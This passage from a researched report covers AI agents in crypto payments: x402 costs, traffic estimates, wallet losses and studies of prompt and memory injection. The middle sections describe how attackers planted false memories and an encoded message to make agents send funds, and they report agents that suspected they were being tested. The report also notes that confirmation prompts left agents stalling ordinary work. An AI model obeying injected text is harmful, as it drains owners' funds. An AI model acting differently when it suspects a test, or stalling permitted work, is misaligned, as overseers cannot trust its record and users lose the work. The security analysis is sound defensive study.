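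Sellers can also reduce the card fee per request by taking money in advance. If the agent's owner pays the forecast service $10 by card, the fee is 59 cents, or about 0.3 cents for each of 200 forecasts. That is barely more than the higher gas estimate. Many AI companies already sell access to their models this way. But someone has to open an account with each seller and leave money there, which is inconvenient for an agent that wants one forecast from a service it has just discovered. x402 therefore has a large cost advantage for one-off purchases from many sellers, but a small one for repeated purchases from the same seller.

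### Why earlier micropayments failed

To explain why the web came to depend on advertising, Allen and colleagues put more weight on the effort of deciding whether to pay than on fees, the usual explanation. People found it tiring to judge whether each article or song was worth a few cents, and online shops did better by bundling many small decisions into one larger purchase. Cryptocurrency offers some evidence for this view, because it lowered the cost of small payments years before AI agents appeared and micropayments still didn't catch on.

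An agent can make such decisions quickly, and its owner only has to set a policy once. This is the best reason to expect a different outcome this time, but it depends on the owner letting the agent pay without asking. An owner who has to approve a 5-cent forecast must still decide whether it is worth buying. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that many wallets still ask a person to approve payments.

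### Card systems, ACP and MPP

Visa's report, commissioned with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes agents that shop for people from software that buys from other software. An agent booking a flight makes an ordinary-sized payment to a merchant that already takes cards. The 30-cent fee hardly matters, and the buyer can dispute the charge. x402 has no built-in equivalent of a card dispute, so a refund depends on the seller. Visa expects shopping agents to keep using cards and stablecoins to become the main way to make tiny payments. Visa has a commercial interest in card use, but the difference in fees supports its forecast.

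ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that a user can buy something without leaving the conversation. Google's AP2 provides a way to prove that the user authorized what the agent bought.

The closest rival to x402 is the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and Tempo launched in March 2026. It begins with the same 402 response, but the agent can pay either with stablecoins on Tempo or by card through Stripe (Armani, 2026, *Dune Digest 051*). MPP also has "sessions", in which the agent authorizes a maximum amount and then makes many small payments against it. According to CryptoSlate, a session takes two blockchain transactions no matter how many payments it contains. An agent could buy 1,000 answers at a tenth of a cent each and incur gas fees twice, instead of 1,000 times with x402's basic pay-per-request method.

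In its first few weeks, MPP handled about $25,000 in 115,000 payments, an average of 22 cents. It is hard to tell from public records how MPP has done against x402 since then. Dune's *Agentic payments* dataset, for example, covers only the MPP payments that settle on Tempo, so it misses card payments. ACP purchases don't appear on a blockchain either. Nearly all the public evidence on agent payments therefore comes from x402.

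### How much of the traffic comes from AI agents

x402 doesn't require the payer to be an AI agent. A script that checks the weather every hour can follow the same seven steps and leave an identical record. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, tried to estimate the agents' share anyway.

Hodge counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments that known facilitators had submitted on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. The average payment was about 26 cents. Hodge then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than 10 different buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total, in payments that looked like commerce.

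Two tests narrowed this further. Under the permissive test, a payer could be an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required the payer to have paid this way for months, and either to be listed in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. By value, 7.5% of the screened payments passed the permissive test, which is about $1.9 million, or 3.6% of the original $52.7 million. Only 0.6% passed the strict test, which is about $0.15 million, or 0.3% of the original total.

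Hodge also says agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. This fits the strict test much better than $1.9 million over the 16 months, which would average about $120,000 a month.

The requirement that amounts vary excludes many payers. Hodge assumes that a real agent tries different products, while a script pays the same price repeatedly. But an agent that buys the same 5-cent forecast every morning would fail both tests, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents may be single-purpose. The earlier screening could also discard real sales by a new service with only nine customers.

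Scripts could also be miscounted as agents. For example, a script that buys AI-generated text priced by length would pay varying amounts even though no model decides what to buy. The 0.6% and 7.5% figures come from two definitions of an agent, so the true share could be outside that range.

### Payments that go in circles

Blockchain data can show more directly whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. Ling and colleagues examined this in a study published in July 2026. They collected 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They then grouped wallets that had received their first money from the same unusual source, or whose addresses ended in the same improbable pattern, and traced where each group's money went.

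| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group that no money left | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| To a linked wallet, in a group that some money did leave | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To a wallet with no detected link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Ling and colleagues call only the first row fictitious. Nearly all of that row comes from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another.

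The second row is harder to interpret. In one large group, a funder gave 337 wallets either $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, advertised under the name lnpay, which returned 98% of the $415,765 it received to the funder. The net outlay was $6,917, about a fiftieth of a cent per payment. This looks like a way to generate a large number of payments cheaply, but companies that manage wallets for customers also fund them from one account, and some of these transfers could reflect real purchases. The researchers make no claim about intent, but argue that such payments shouldn't count as adoption in either case, just as a payment company's internal bookkeeping doesn't count as sales.

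Operators have a motive to inflate the count, because public rankings order services by number of payments and some crypto projects promote their tokens with the same figures. Facilitators were covering the gas fees, so an extra payment cost the operator almost nothing. The largest facilitator began charging per payment on January 1, 2026, and the biggest sustained fall in volume followed. Some of the large groups were also winding down that month, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

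The study estimates independent spending on Base at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all spending not shown to be fictitious. The lower one counts only payments from unlinked wallets to services listed in Coinbase's public catalog, so it misses unlisted sellers. It is close to Hodge's strict estimate of $0.15 million, but the two don't confirm each other, because Ling and colleagues didn't test whether the payers were AI agents.

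Models trained on human-labeled examples flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers with no detected links as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence, because real agents also pay small, regular amounts around the clock, and the people labeling the examples may have mistaken that pattern for manufactured traffic.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for x402 range from millions of dollars to billions. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics firm, found about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September 2026. With other chains included, the total exceeds 165 million payments and $50 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

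| Count | Chains | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge (TRM Labs) | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis | Base | To September 2026 | 138.5 million | Not given |
| Visa and Artemis, after removing fake and test payments | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
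| Bitquery | Base, Polygon, Ethereum, Arbitrum, Optimism | August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Ling and colleagues found another 49.5 million payments on Solana, but this count is an upper limit because x402 payments there carry no distinctive mark. Most totals leave out other networks. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports 8 million x402 payments in one month on the XRP Ledger, which Hodge did not include.

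November and December 2025 account for 107 million of the 136.7 million payments in the Base study, so any running total that includes those two months will be large even if current activity is low. Payments averaged about 145,500 a day from January to June 2026, down from over 2 million a day in November.

**Token minting.** Much of the early surge in October 2025 came from PING, a memecoin that people could create, or "mint", by sending small USDC payments through x402. These were real x402 payments between different parties, so screening out self-payments doesn't remove them. But people were buying a speculative token, which is little evidence of whether agents will pay for data or computing.

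Bitquery's August total of $2.59 billion covers every USDC transfer made with a signed authorization, whether or not x402 was involved. About 88% of it went through one bridge contract on Arbitrum, which moves USDC between blockchains. The remaining $317 million still includes transfers from a trading venue on Polygon and large transfers on Ethereum.

Bitquery then used very small payments as a rough sign of automated buying. These made up 71% of all payments, and 83% of them came from two repeating patterns, one on Base and one on Polygon. Without those patterns, about 2.2 million a month remained. Bitquery says the small payments on Base and Polygon were worth about $57,000 in total, but that must be too low because the Polygon pattern alone accounts for $57,115. The wallet behind the Base pattern sent another 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each in 52 days, or roughly $92,000.

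The rule for deciding which transfers count as x402 payments can change the total a thousandfold, even for one chain over one period. Ling and colleagues got $42.3 billion on Base when they included every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed an authorized payment. Counting only the authorized transfers gave $772 million, and limiting these to known x402 facilitators gave $44.1 million. Only $13.3 million of the $44.1 million reached a service in Coinbase's catalog.

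Lists of facilitators are a further source of error. Bitquery found that the address publicly labeled as Coinbase's facilitator settled no payments on Base during its study, while 20 unlabeled wallets with the same funder relayed nine in ten. Forkast reports 169 million payments on Base by July 2026, about 30 million more than Chainalysis counted there two months later. A running total can't go down, so the two counts must use different definitions or at least one must be wrong. Different facilitator lists might explain the gap.

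FintecDaily reports that 87% of the payments Chainalysis counted on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents. An earlier Chainalysis analysis found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. A small number of large payments therefore accounts for most of the 26-cent average in Hodge's data, and the typical purchase is a few cents or less.

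### The case for growth

Large companies are making x402 easier to use. Forkast reports that Amazon's cloud business added support for it in July 2026 and that Cloudflare has a waiting list for a service that would charge for web pages and data. The payments company Block joined the foundation behind the standard in September, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026). These companies already serve a large share of the web, so their support matters more than another crypto start-up's would. If millions of websites can charge software by changing their settings, agents will have far more to buy.

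Some evidence also points to repeat use. Chainalysis found that, over six months, wallets that began with a test payment to themselves became four times as likely to go on to pay someone else. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that users are spending faster and repeatedly topping up their wallets. Ling and colleagues found that payments to advertised services rise and fall over the day, whereas the self-paying wallets make payments at a nearly constant rate. The daily rhythm suggests that people start much of the real activity, perhaps by giving agents tasks during working hours.

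Bitquery's data points to a small but stable core of sellers. Of the roughly 1,300 sellers on Base that took at least 10 payments in July 2026, about three quarters were still selling in August. Of the 95 that took at least 1,000, 97% were still selling. Most other sellers had only tried x402 out, and fewer than 6% of all July sellers took any payment in August. The median seller in August earned $2.50 that month.

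Dollar volume has fallen steeply. Cryptopolitan reports a record of just over $10 million for one week in November 2025. Its figures for the week of August 17, 2026 add up to about $368,000 across four chains. Much of the November volume was circular, though, so real spending fell by less and may even have grown. CryptoSlate reports that monthly payments rose 12.5-fold from February to May 2026. Its count peaks at 4.85 million payments in December 2025, while Ling and colleagues counted 43 million that month on Base alone, so CryptoSlate's count probably excludes most circular payments.

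### What crypto adds

Even strong growth in x402 use would not show that agents need crypto, since conventional systems can automate payments too. It also would not provide the numerical comparison that Allen and colleagues want from the industry. Their survey for the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3) suggests that crypto's advantages might be low fees and neutrality, meaning that a blockchain treats an agent's payment like anyone else's.

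x402 as people use it today weakens the argument from neutrality. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value was in USDC, which Circle can freeze. One facilitator handled 64% of the payments on Base in Ling and colleagues' data. Sellers could switch to another facilitator or another token, but at present two companies could interrupt most of the traffic.

A cost comparison should set x402 against prepaid accounts and MPP sessions as well as single card payments. It should also include the gas that facilitators have been paying, since they may stop. Whether x402 is cheaper will depend on how agents shop. Ling and colleagues found that 95% of payers on Solana sent at least nine tenths of their payments to a single recipient. Much of that traffic may be manufactured, so it is a poor guide to how real customers behave. But if real agents also settle on one or two suppliers, paying from a $10 prepaid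 balance would cost them about as little as using x402.

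## Agents that lost their funds through mistakes and manipulation

Most x402 purchases are so small that one bad payment hardly matters, but agents with larger balances can lose far more. Between March 2025 and May 2026, three wallets linked to AI agents each lost tokens with a quoted value of more than $100,000. People suspected in all three cases that somebody had tricked the AI, but this was the main cause only in the theft from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok.

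### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a framework for running personal AI agents. He gave it a Solana wallet holding $50,000, an account on X and tools for trading tokens. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the goal was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Strangers soon launched a memecoin called LOBSTAR and sent the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The wallet also collected fees whenever anyone traded the coin.

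When someone on X asked the agent for money, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking remark. On the weekend of February 21, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and then sent the user all the LOBSTAR in its wallet, about 52.4 million tokens.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash traces the transfer to a crash some hours earlier and says there was no prompt injection. The agent had generated a tool call with a name over the model provider's 200-character limit. The faulty call stayed in the transcript, so the provider rejected every later request in that conversation, and Pash had to start a new one.

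OpenClaw has a safeguard against this kind of memory loss. When a conversation gets too long, the software prompts the model to save anything important to files, then replaces the older messages with a summary. The crash bypassed that step. Files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but none recorded that the wallet held about 52 million LOBSTAR.

Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of tipping from those conversations but did not learn how much it already held. It bought tokens for a tip and checked the wallet's balance only afterward, so it mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent it all.

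Pash writes that he lost the money "because of a two-hundred-character limit on a tool name", but the crash explains only part of the error. The agent could look up the balance at any time, and checking it before the purchase would have shown the tokens already there. At that day's quoted price, $300 bought about 36,000 LOBSTAR, but the agent sent nearly 1,500 times as many. A line of ordinary code comparing the two amounts would have caught the mistake.

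Others explained the transfer differently. Observers suspected a decimal or interface error, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). A misplaced decimal point would be unlikely to produce exactly the wallet's full balance, so Pash's account fits the transaction record better. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, according to SolanaFloor. The wallet did profit from the attention, since it earned fees on trading that reached about $42 million within 24 hours. Pash's account is believable because it is specific and he admits an oversight of his own, but he is the only source for what happened inside the sessions. The agent's own post doesn't help explain the transfer, because it gave the intended tip as $4 when the agent had just bought about $300 of tokens for it.

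Pash valued the lost tokens at roughly $450,000 and Whale Alert at $441,788, while DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives about $250,000. Whale Alert and DEXTools agree on the number of tokens, so they must have used different prices, which is easy to do with a new memecoin. SolanaFloor valued the same tokens at almost $550,000 a little later, after news of the mistake had pushed the price up.

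The recipient sold within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, so none of these figures is what he got. SolanaFloor says he sold all the tokens, in which case he received about 9% of their quoted value. Whale Alert says he sold only some, so he may have kept the rest. Selling 5% of the supply at once would have pushed the price down too far to bring in anything close to $441,788. If he sold everything, about $40,000 is the best estimate of what the agent gave away.

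Strangers had given the wallet most of those tokens, so Pash had not paid for them either. He writes that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, six times what he had put in.

### AIXBT

AIXBT, the market commentator on Virtuals, lost 55.5 ether on March 18, 2025. Poddar (2025), in *AiXBT token slides 6% after AI influencer suffers hack*, values the loss at about $104,000 and says that the hacker "manipulated" an AI-driven wallet, which suggests that someone fooled the model. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at $106,200 and reports instead that the attacker broke into the agent's dashboard, the control panel its operators use, and queued two fraudulent prompts telling the agent to transfer the funds.

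The closest thing to a first-hand account is an X post by AIXBT's maintainer, known as rxbt, reproduced in Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH*. The maintainer wrote that a hacker got into "a secure dashboard" at 2 a.m. UTC and queued "2 malicious replies", which led to the transfer, and that the AI itself was fine.

If the intruder queued finished replies, the model may never have processed them. If the intruder queued prompts, the model followed instructions from its operators' own channel, with little to distinguish them from legitimate ones. In either case, the dashboard's access controls failed first. Prompt injection normally doesn't require a break-in, because the attacker puts the text somewhere anyone can write, such as a web page or a reply on X.

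The maintainer had a reason to defend the AI, because the price of AIXBT's token depends on the agent's reputation. Still, the team responded to the theft by moving servers, replacing keys and suspending access to the dashboard, which are normal steps after a breach. Poddar's account also gives no detail of how anyone might have manipulated the model. The evidence therefore favors a breach over manipulation, although most of it comes from the maintainer.

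Better login security might have prevented the loss of the 55.5 ether, but making the model resistant to every form of trickery would not have. A limit on transfers would have helped only if someone logged in to the dashboard could not raise it. Anyone who counts AIXBT as prompt injection will also overestimate how often attackers have stolen real money by fooling a model.

### The Grok-linked wallet

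Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on X. Bankr is a crypto service that people can use by posting plain-language requests to its bot, Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. On May 4, 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an outside address on Base.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked wider transfer powers on Bankr. An encoded message then led Grok to publish a payment instruction in plain text, and Bankrbot executed it as though it came from the wallet's owner. The attacker's message has since disappeared from X, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s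 crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relied on other people's posts about it.

Grok decoded some text for a user and posted the answer, which is fairly ordinary for a chatbot. The more serious failure was in Bankr's software, which treated a public post from Grok's account as proof that the owner wanted a payment, even though strangers can get Grok to post all sorts of things.

Bankr's developers already knew about this problem. ForkLog quotes one of them explaining that Bankrbot had earlier stopped responding to Grok because Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". CryptoSlate reports that the rewritten version of the agent lacked this block. Bankr added a stronger block after the theft.

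It is also unclear who was responsible for the wallet. According to Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered it, and whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. Bankr says it holds no keys to the wallet, but BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. Bankr pointed users to settings that restrict what a wallet can do, including one that turns off payments triggered by replies on X, but an owner has to switch them on, and apparently no owner was monitoring Grok's wallet.

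*The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), from the security firm QuillAudits, classes the theft differently, listing a $170,000 loss at Bankr among thefts that used compromised private keys. This is hard to reconcile with the public record, because an attacker with the key could have signed a transfer directly, without involving Grok or Bankrbot.

QuillAudits may have meant another incident at Bankr two weeks later, although the amount fits the first one better. On May 19 Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets, and promised to reimburse the owners. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, suspected the attacker had exploited the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker. Bankr didn't explain in its short statement how the attacker got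 in, so the cause of the second incident is less certain.

Estimates of the May 4 loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly sold them, but the proceeds are unclear and, as with LOBSTAR, could have been well below the quoted value. 0xDeployer says that 80% of the funds were returned, which would leave about $35,000 missing based on BeInCrypto's figure. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, says the attacker offered to return the money only after its members had found his personal details, which a more careful thief might have kept hidden.

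### False memories in ElizaOS agents

A year earlier, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had demonstrated a simpler version of the Grok attack in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a request for money. The agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then on Ethereum with real funds. ElizaOS kept the private key away from the model, which protected the key from theft, but the model could still send money by calling the transfer function.

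The researchers describe everything the model sees at a given moment as its context,

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is outside data such as web pages and replies on X, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the stored history of past interactions. An attacker can try to add text to p, d or h. Prompt injection works through p or d. Memory injection works through h, and it can do so long after the attacker has left.

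Patlan and colleagues stopped their first attack by marking replies from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. The defense failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. ElizaOS kept one history for all users and apps, so the record of that transfer made the attacker's request look routine.

The researchers then used Discord, a chat service, to get the agent to store a made-up exchange as though it had happened. The agent's visible reply dealt only with a harmless question, so an onlooker would have noticed nothing odd. Later, when a different user on X asked for a transfer, the agent sent the test funds to the attacker's address. The user's request was genuine and contained no malicious text, so a filter that checked only incoming messages would have passed it.

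In another test, the researchers assumed that an attacker could already write to the agent's memory database. They added one false instruction, and the agent redirected a payment on a Cosmos test network. Like the AIXBT theft, this attack depends on stolen or badly protected access. Patlan and colleagues think it is feasible because many ElizaOS agents keep their memory with online storage services.

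To find out how often such attacks work, the researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, and voting or managing NFTs (unique tokens). An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as buying a different token or changing a vote.

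Patlan and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 under three sets of standing instructions. The default set gave no specific warning about attacks. The "secure" set told the model to distrust instructions found in its memory or in tool outputs. The "confirmation" set told it to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three also marked retrieved text as data rather than instructions. Pooled across all the tasks, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

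| Model | Prompt injection: default | Secure | Confirmation | Memory injection: default | Secure | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the four, almost always resisted prompt injection but followed false memories about half the time on average. Instructions to ask for confirmation reduced successful attacks on every model, but they also prevented much of the ordinary work. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 90% of the tasks under the default instructions and only 19% under the confirmation instructions. It probably kept asking for approvals, and the simulation had no user to give them. If so, part of the drop in successful attacks came from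 agents that did nothing.

The memory figures also cover only attacks in which the false record is already in the agent's memory. They don't measure how hard it is to get it there, so they overstate the chance that a full attack succeeds. The comparison between the two kinds of attack is also slightly uneven. The prompt injections came in a conspicuous wrapper that had worked well in an earlier benchmark, but newer models may have learned to recognize it. The false memories came with a neutral introduction that presented them as relevant records of the agent's own past plans.

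The researchers got much better results by training a model to resist the attacks. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 normal requests. On 31 simpler, single-step tasks, successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 attempts (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%). The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so it had not simply learned to refuse requests.

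This is promising, but Patlan and colleagues tested the trained model on the same general kind of attack it was trained on. An attacker who knows about the training can look for a different kind. They also did not test the model on the longer tasks, where an agent reads more material before it acts.

### Newer models and on-chain fraud

The models in CrAIBench are now well out of date. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small test of more recent ones, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each operated a wallet through 10 tasks. Six contained a fraud, such as a false invoice, a fake trading pool or a free token offer designed to empty the wallet.

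Opus avoided five of the six. Haiku did worse. Its own report shows that it also tried to accept the token offer and a request to hand over ownership of a contract, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked both attempts. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful or less so. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results can show that a fraud works but not how often.

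Both models fell for a fake bridge between blockchains that was described in the documentation the agents consulted. In a scripted version of the same fraud, two AI reviewers also approved the deposit, but a simple list of permitted addresses blocked it. The false memories in CrAIBench worked similarly, since in both cases the false information was in material that the agent had reason to rely on. Newer models seem better at ignoring strangers' instructions than at noticing that a reference source is wrong.

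*ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents against fraudulent websites in several languages. A third of the English-language sites were investment scams, and the rest covered other kinds of online fraud. The English-language sites deceived the agents 25% of the time, compared with 15% to 22% for sites in other languages. The researchers attribute the gap to the types of scam rather than the language. The agents could see and read 99.5% of the warning signs, so their failures were mostly errors of judgment. Some agents also suspected that they were being tested, which may have made them warier than they would be with a real customer's money. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the possibility of a test in 70% of its attempts.

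Defenses outside the model can do better on the attacks they are built for. *LivePI* (2026) tested OpenClaw agents in settings that included access to crypto wallets. No attacks succeeded against two layers of defense, which included rules that reviewed or blocked access to wallet credentials. During ordinary work, the defense sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. However, the attacks came from the benchmark's existing suite, and a thief would adapt to the rules.

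Algithami proposes testing agents by having them do normal work while reading hostile web pages, token descriptions and error messages. Under this proposal, an agent that resists fewer than 99% of the attacks would be unfit to operate autonomously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result against prompt injection in CrAIBench was 98.9%, just below that threshold, and its results against false memories were far lower.

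Even a 99% success rate at resisting attacks looks low for an agent that anyone on the internet can message. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Posting 100 replies on X costs almost nothing, and one success could empty a wallet with no transfer limit.

### Classing the three losses

Ordinary trading bots follow fixed rules and do not interpret messages, so comparing agents with them helps identify which losses came from using a language model.

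| Loss | Main cause | Would an ordinary trading bot have lost the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Model error | Not in this way, but a similar bug is possible |
| AIXBT | Stolen access | Yes, if its control panel could order transfers |
| Grok-linked wallet | Manipulated input | No |

All three losses happened partly because the agents had too much authority over their funds. Each agent could send a large sum to an address it had no established reason to pay, and no person or separate program checked the transfer first. Pash had chosen this approach deliberately. SolanaFloor reports that he advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

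*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) argues that an outside check can identify a wrong payment without establishing why it was wrong. If the owner has registered a maximum amount and a list of permitted recipients, software can compare each payment with them. It would flag both the Lobstar Wilde transfer, which was an accident, and the Grok transfer, which was a theft. This is a good way to settle a claim afterward, but it prevents a loss only if the check runs before the wallet signs. A limit on the amount would have suited Lobstar Wilde better than a fixed list of recipients, because it routinely tipped strangers.

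**Lobstar Wilde.** A conventional bot would not have read the story about the uncle or decided to send a tip. It could still lose track of its holdings after a crash, and a programmer could easily write code that confuses the total balance with the latest purchase. But the code would repeat that mistake whenever the same conditions arose, so testing could reveal it. Lobstar Wilde had sent tips before without emptying the wallet, and those tips gave no sign of what it would do after a restart.

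**AIXBT.** Someone who takes over a conventional bot's control panel can misuse whatever powers the panel has, but many trading bots have fewer powers than AIXBT did. Crypto exchanges commonly let customers give a bot a key that can place trades but not withdraw funds. With such a key, an intruder could still lose the owner's money through bad trades but could not send it directly to another address.

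The theft from the Grok-linked wallet depended on software that takes payment orders in everyday language, and on a chatbot that a stranger could prompt to write one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, says more generally that the language interface that makes these agents flexible also exposes them to kinds of attack that traditional automated systems don't face.

Conventional trading bots can also be manipulated through their input. Patlan and colleagues describe how someone could use many fake accounts to praise a token, wait for agents that follow social media to buy it, and then sell at the higher price. The same scheme would work on a conventional bot that counts positive posts, but that bot would at least be buying through an exchange, at a price other traders could see. An agent that takes orders in plain language can also be persuaded to give the money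 away.

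## Alpha Arena and AI trading in crypto markets

An agent can also lose money through ordinary trading, without a bug or an attacker. The best-known test of language models' trading is Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which the start-up Nof1 gives models real money to trade with. In the first contest, four of the six models lost about a third or more of their money in 17 days.

### How the first contest worked

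In October 2025 Nof1 gave each AI model $10,000 to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange whose trades anyone can check on-chain. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price without requiring the trader to own the coin. Traders can go long (bet on a rise) or short (bet on a fall), and they can use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money they put up. The leverage limit was 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

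Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that every two or three minutes, software sent each of the six models the latest prices and technical indicators for six large coins, along with the state of its account. The model could open a position, hold it or close it. For each new position, it had to give a confidence score and an exit plan, including prices for taking profits and cutting losses. All six models received the same prompt, with no news and no record of their earlier decisions.

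One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how leverage magnifies gains and losses. With $10,259 in its account, Claude took a long position on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, worth about $67,000. It kept the position through 443 checks over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin hit the $111,000 target and the position closed automatically. Bitcoin had risen 2.8%, and Claude made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. Without a stop-loss order, a 3.8% fall would have led to liquidation, in which the exchange closes a position because the money backing it has nearly run out.

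Nof1 says no person intervened in the trading. In their study of agent tokens, Yu and colleagues could not confirm this from the blockchain for some projects with public addresses, including Alpha Arena.

### Results and fees

Two published lists of the final results agree on the top two models but not on the rest. The second column of figures shows returns calculated from the closing balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

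| Model | Return, Sina | Return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

The lists may record different moments, since the value of leveraged accounts can change a lot in a few hours. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives a 63% loss for OpenAI's model, which matches Sina's figure. On both lists, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%.

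In Nof1's trial runs, the models kept taking small profits that trading fees wiped out. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades, but Gemini still made 238 trades in the live contest, compared with Qwen's 43. Fees depend on the size of the position, so leverage makes them larger relative to the account. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a fee of 0.055% each way for Hyperliquid. At that rate, opening and closing a $20,000 position 238 times would cost $5,236, more than half of the starting balance.

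Nof1 ran another round, Season 1.5, from November 20 to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four parallel contests. Each model started each contest with $10,000, for a total of $320,000 across all models and contests. One contest used a baseline prompt, one required strict loss limits, one showed the models their rivals' standings, and one allowed maximum leverage. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

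The best model was Grok 4.20, which gained 34.6% in the contest that showed rivals' standings. It returned 12.1% across all four contests, so it averaged less than 5% in the other three. Qwen, which had rarely traded in the first season, made 1,418 trades in one contest, compared with Grok's 158 under the same prompt.

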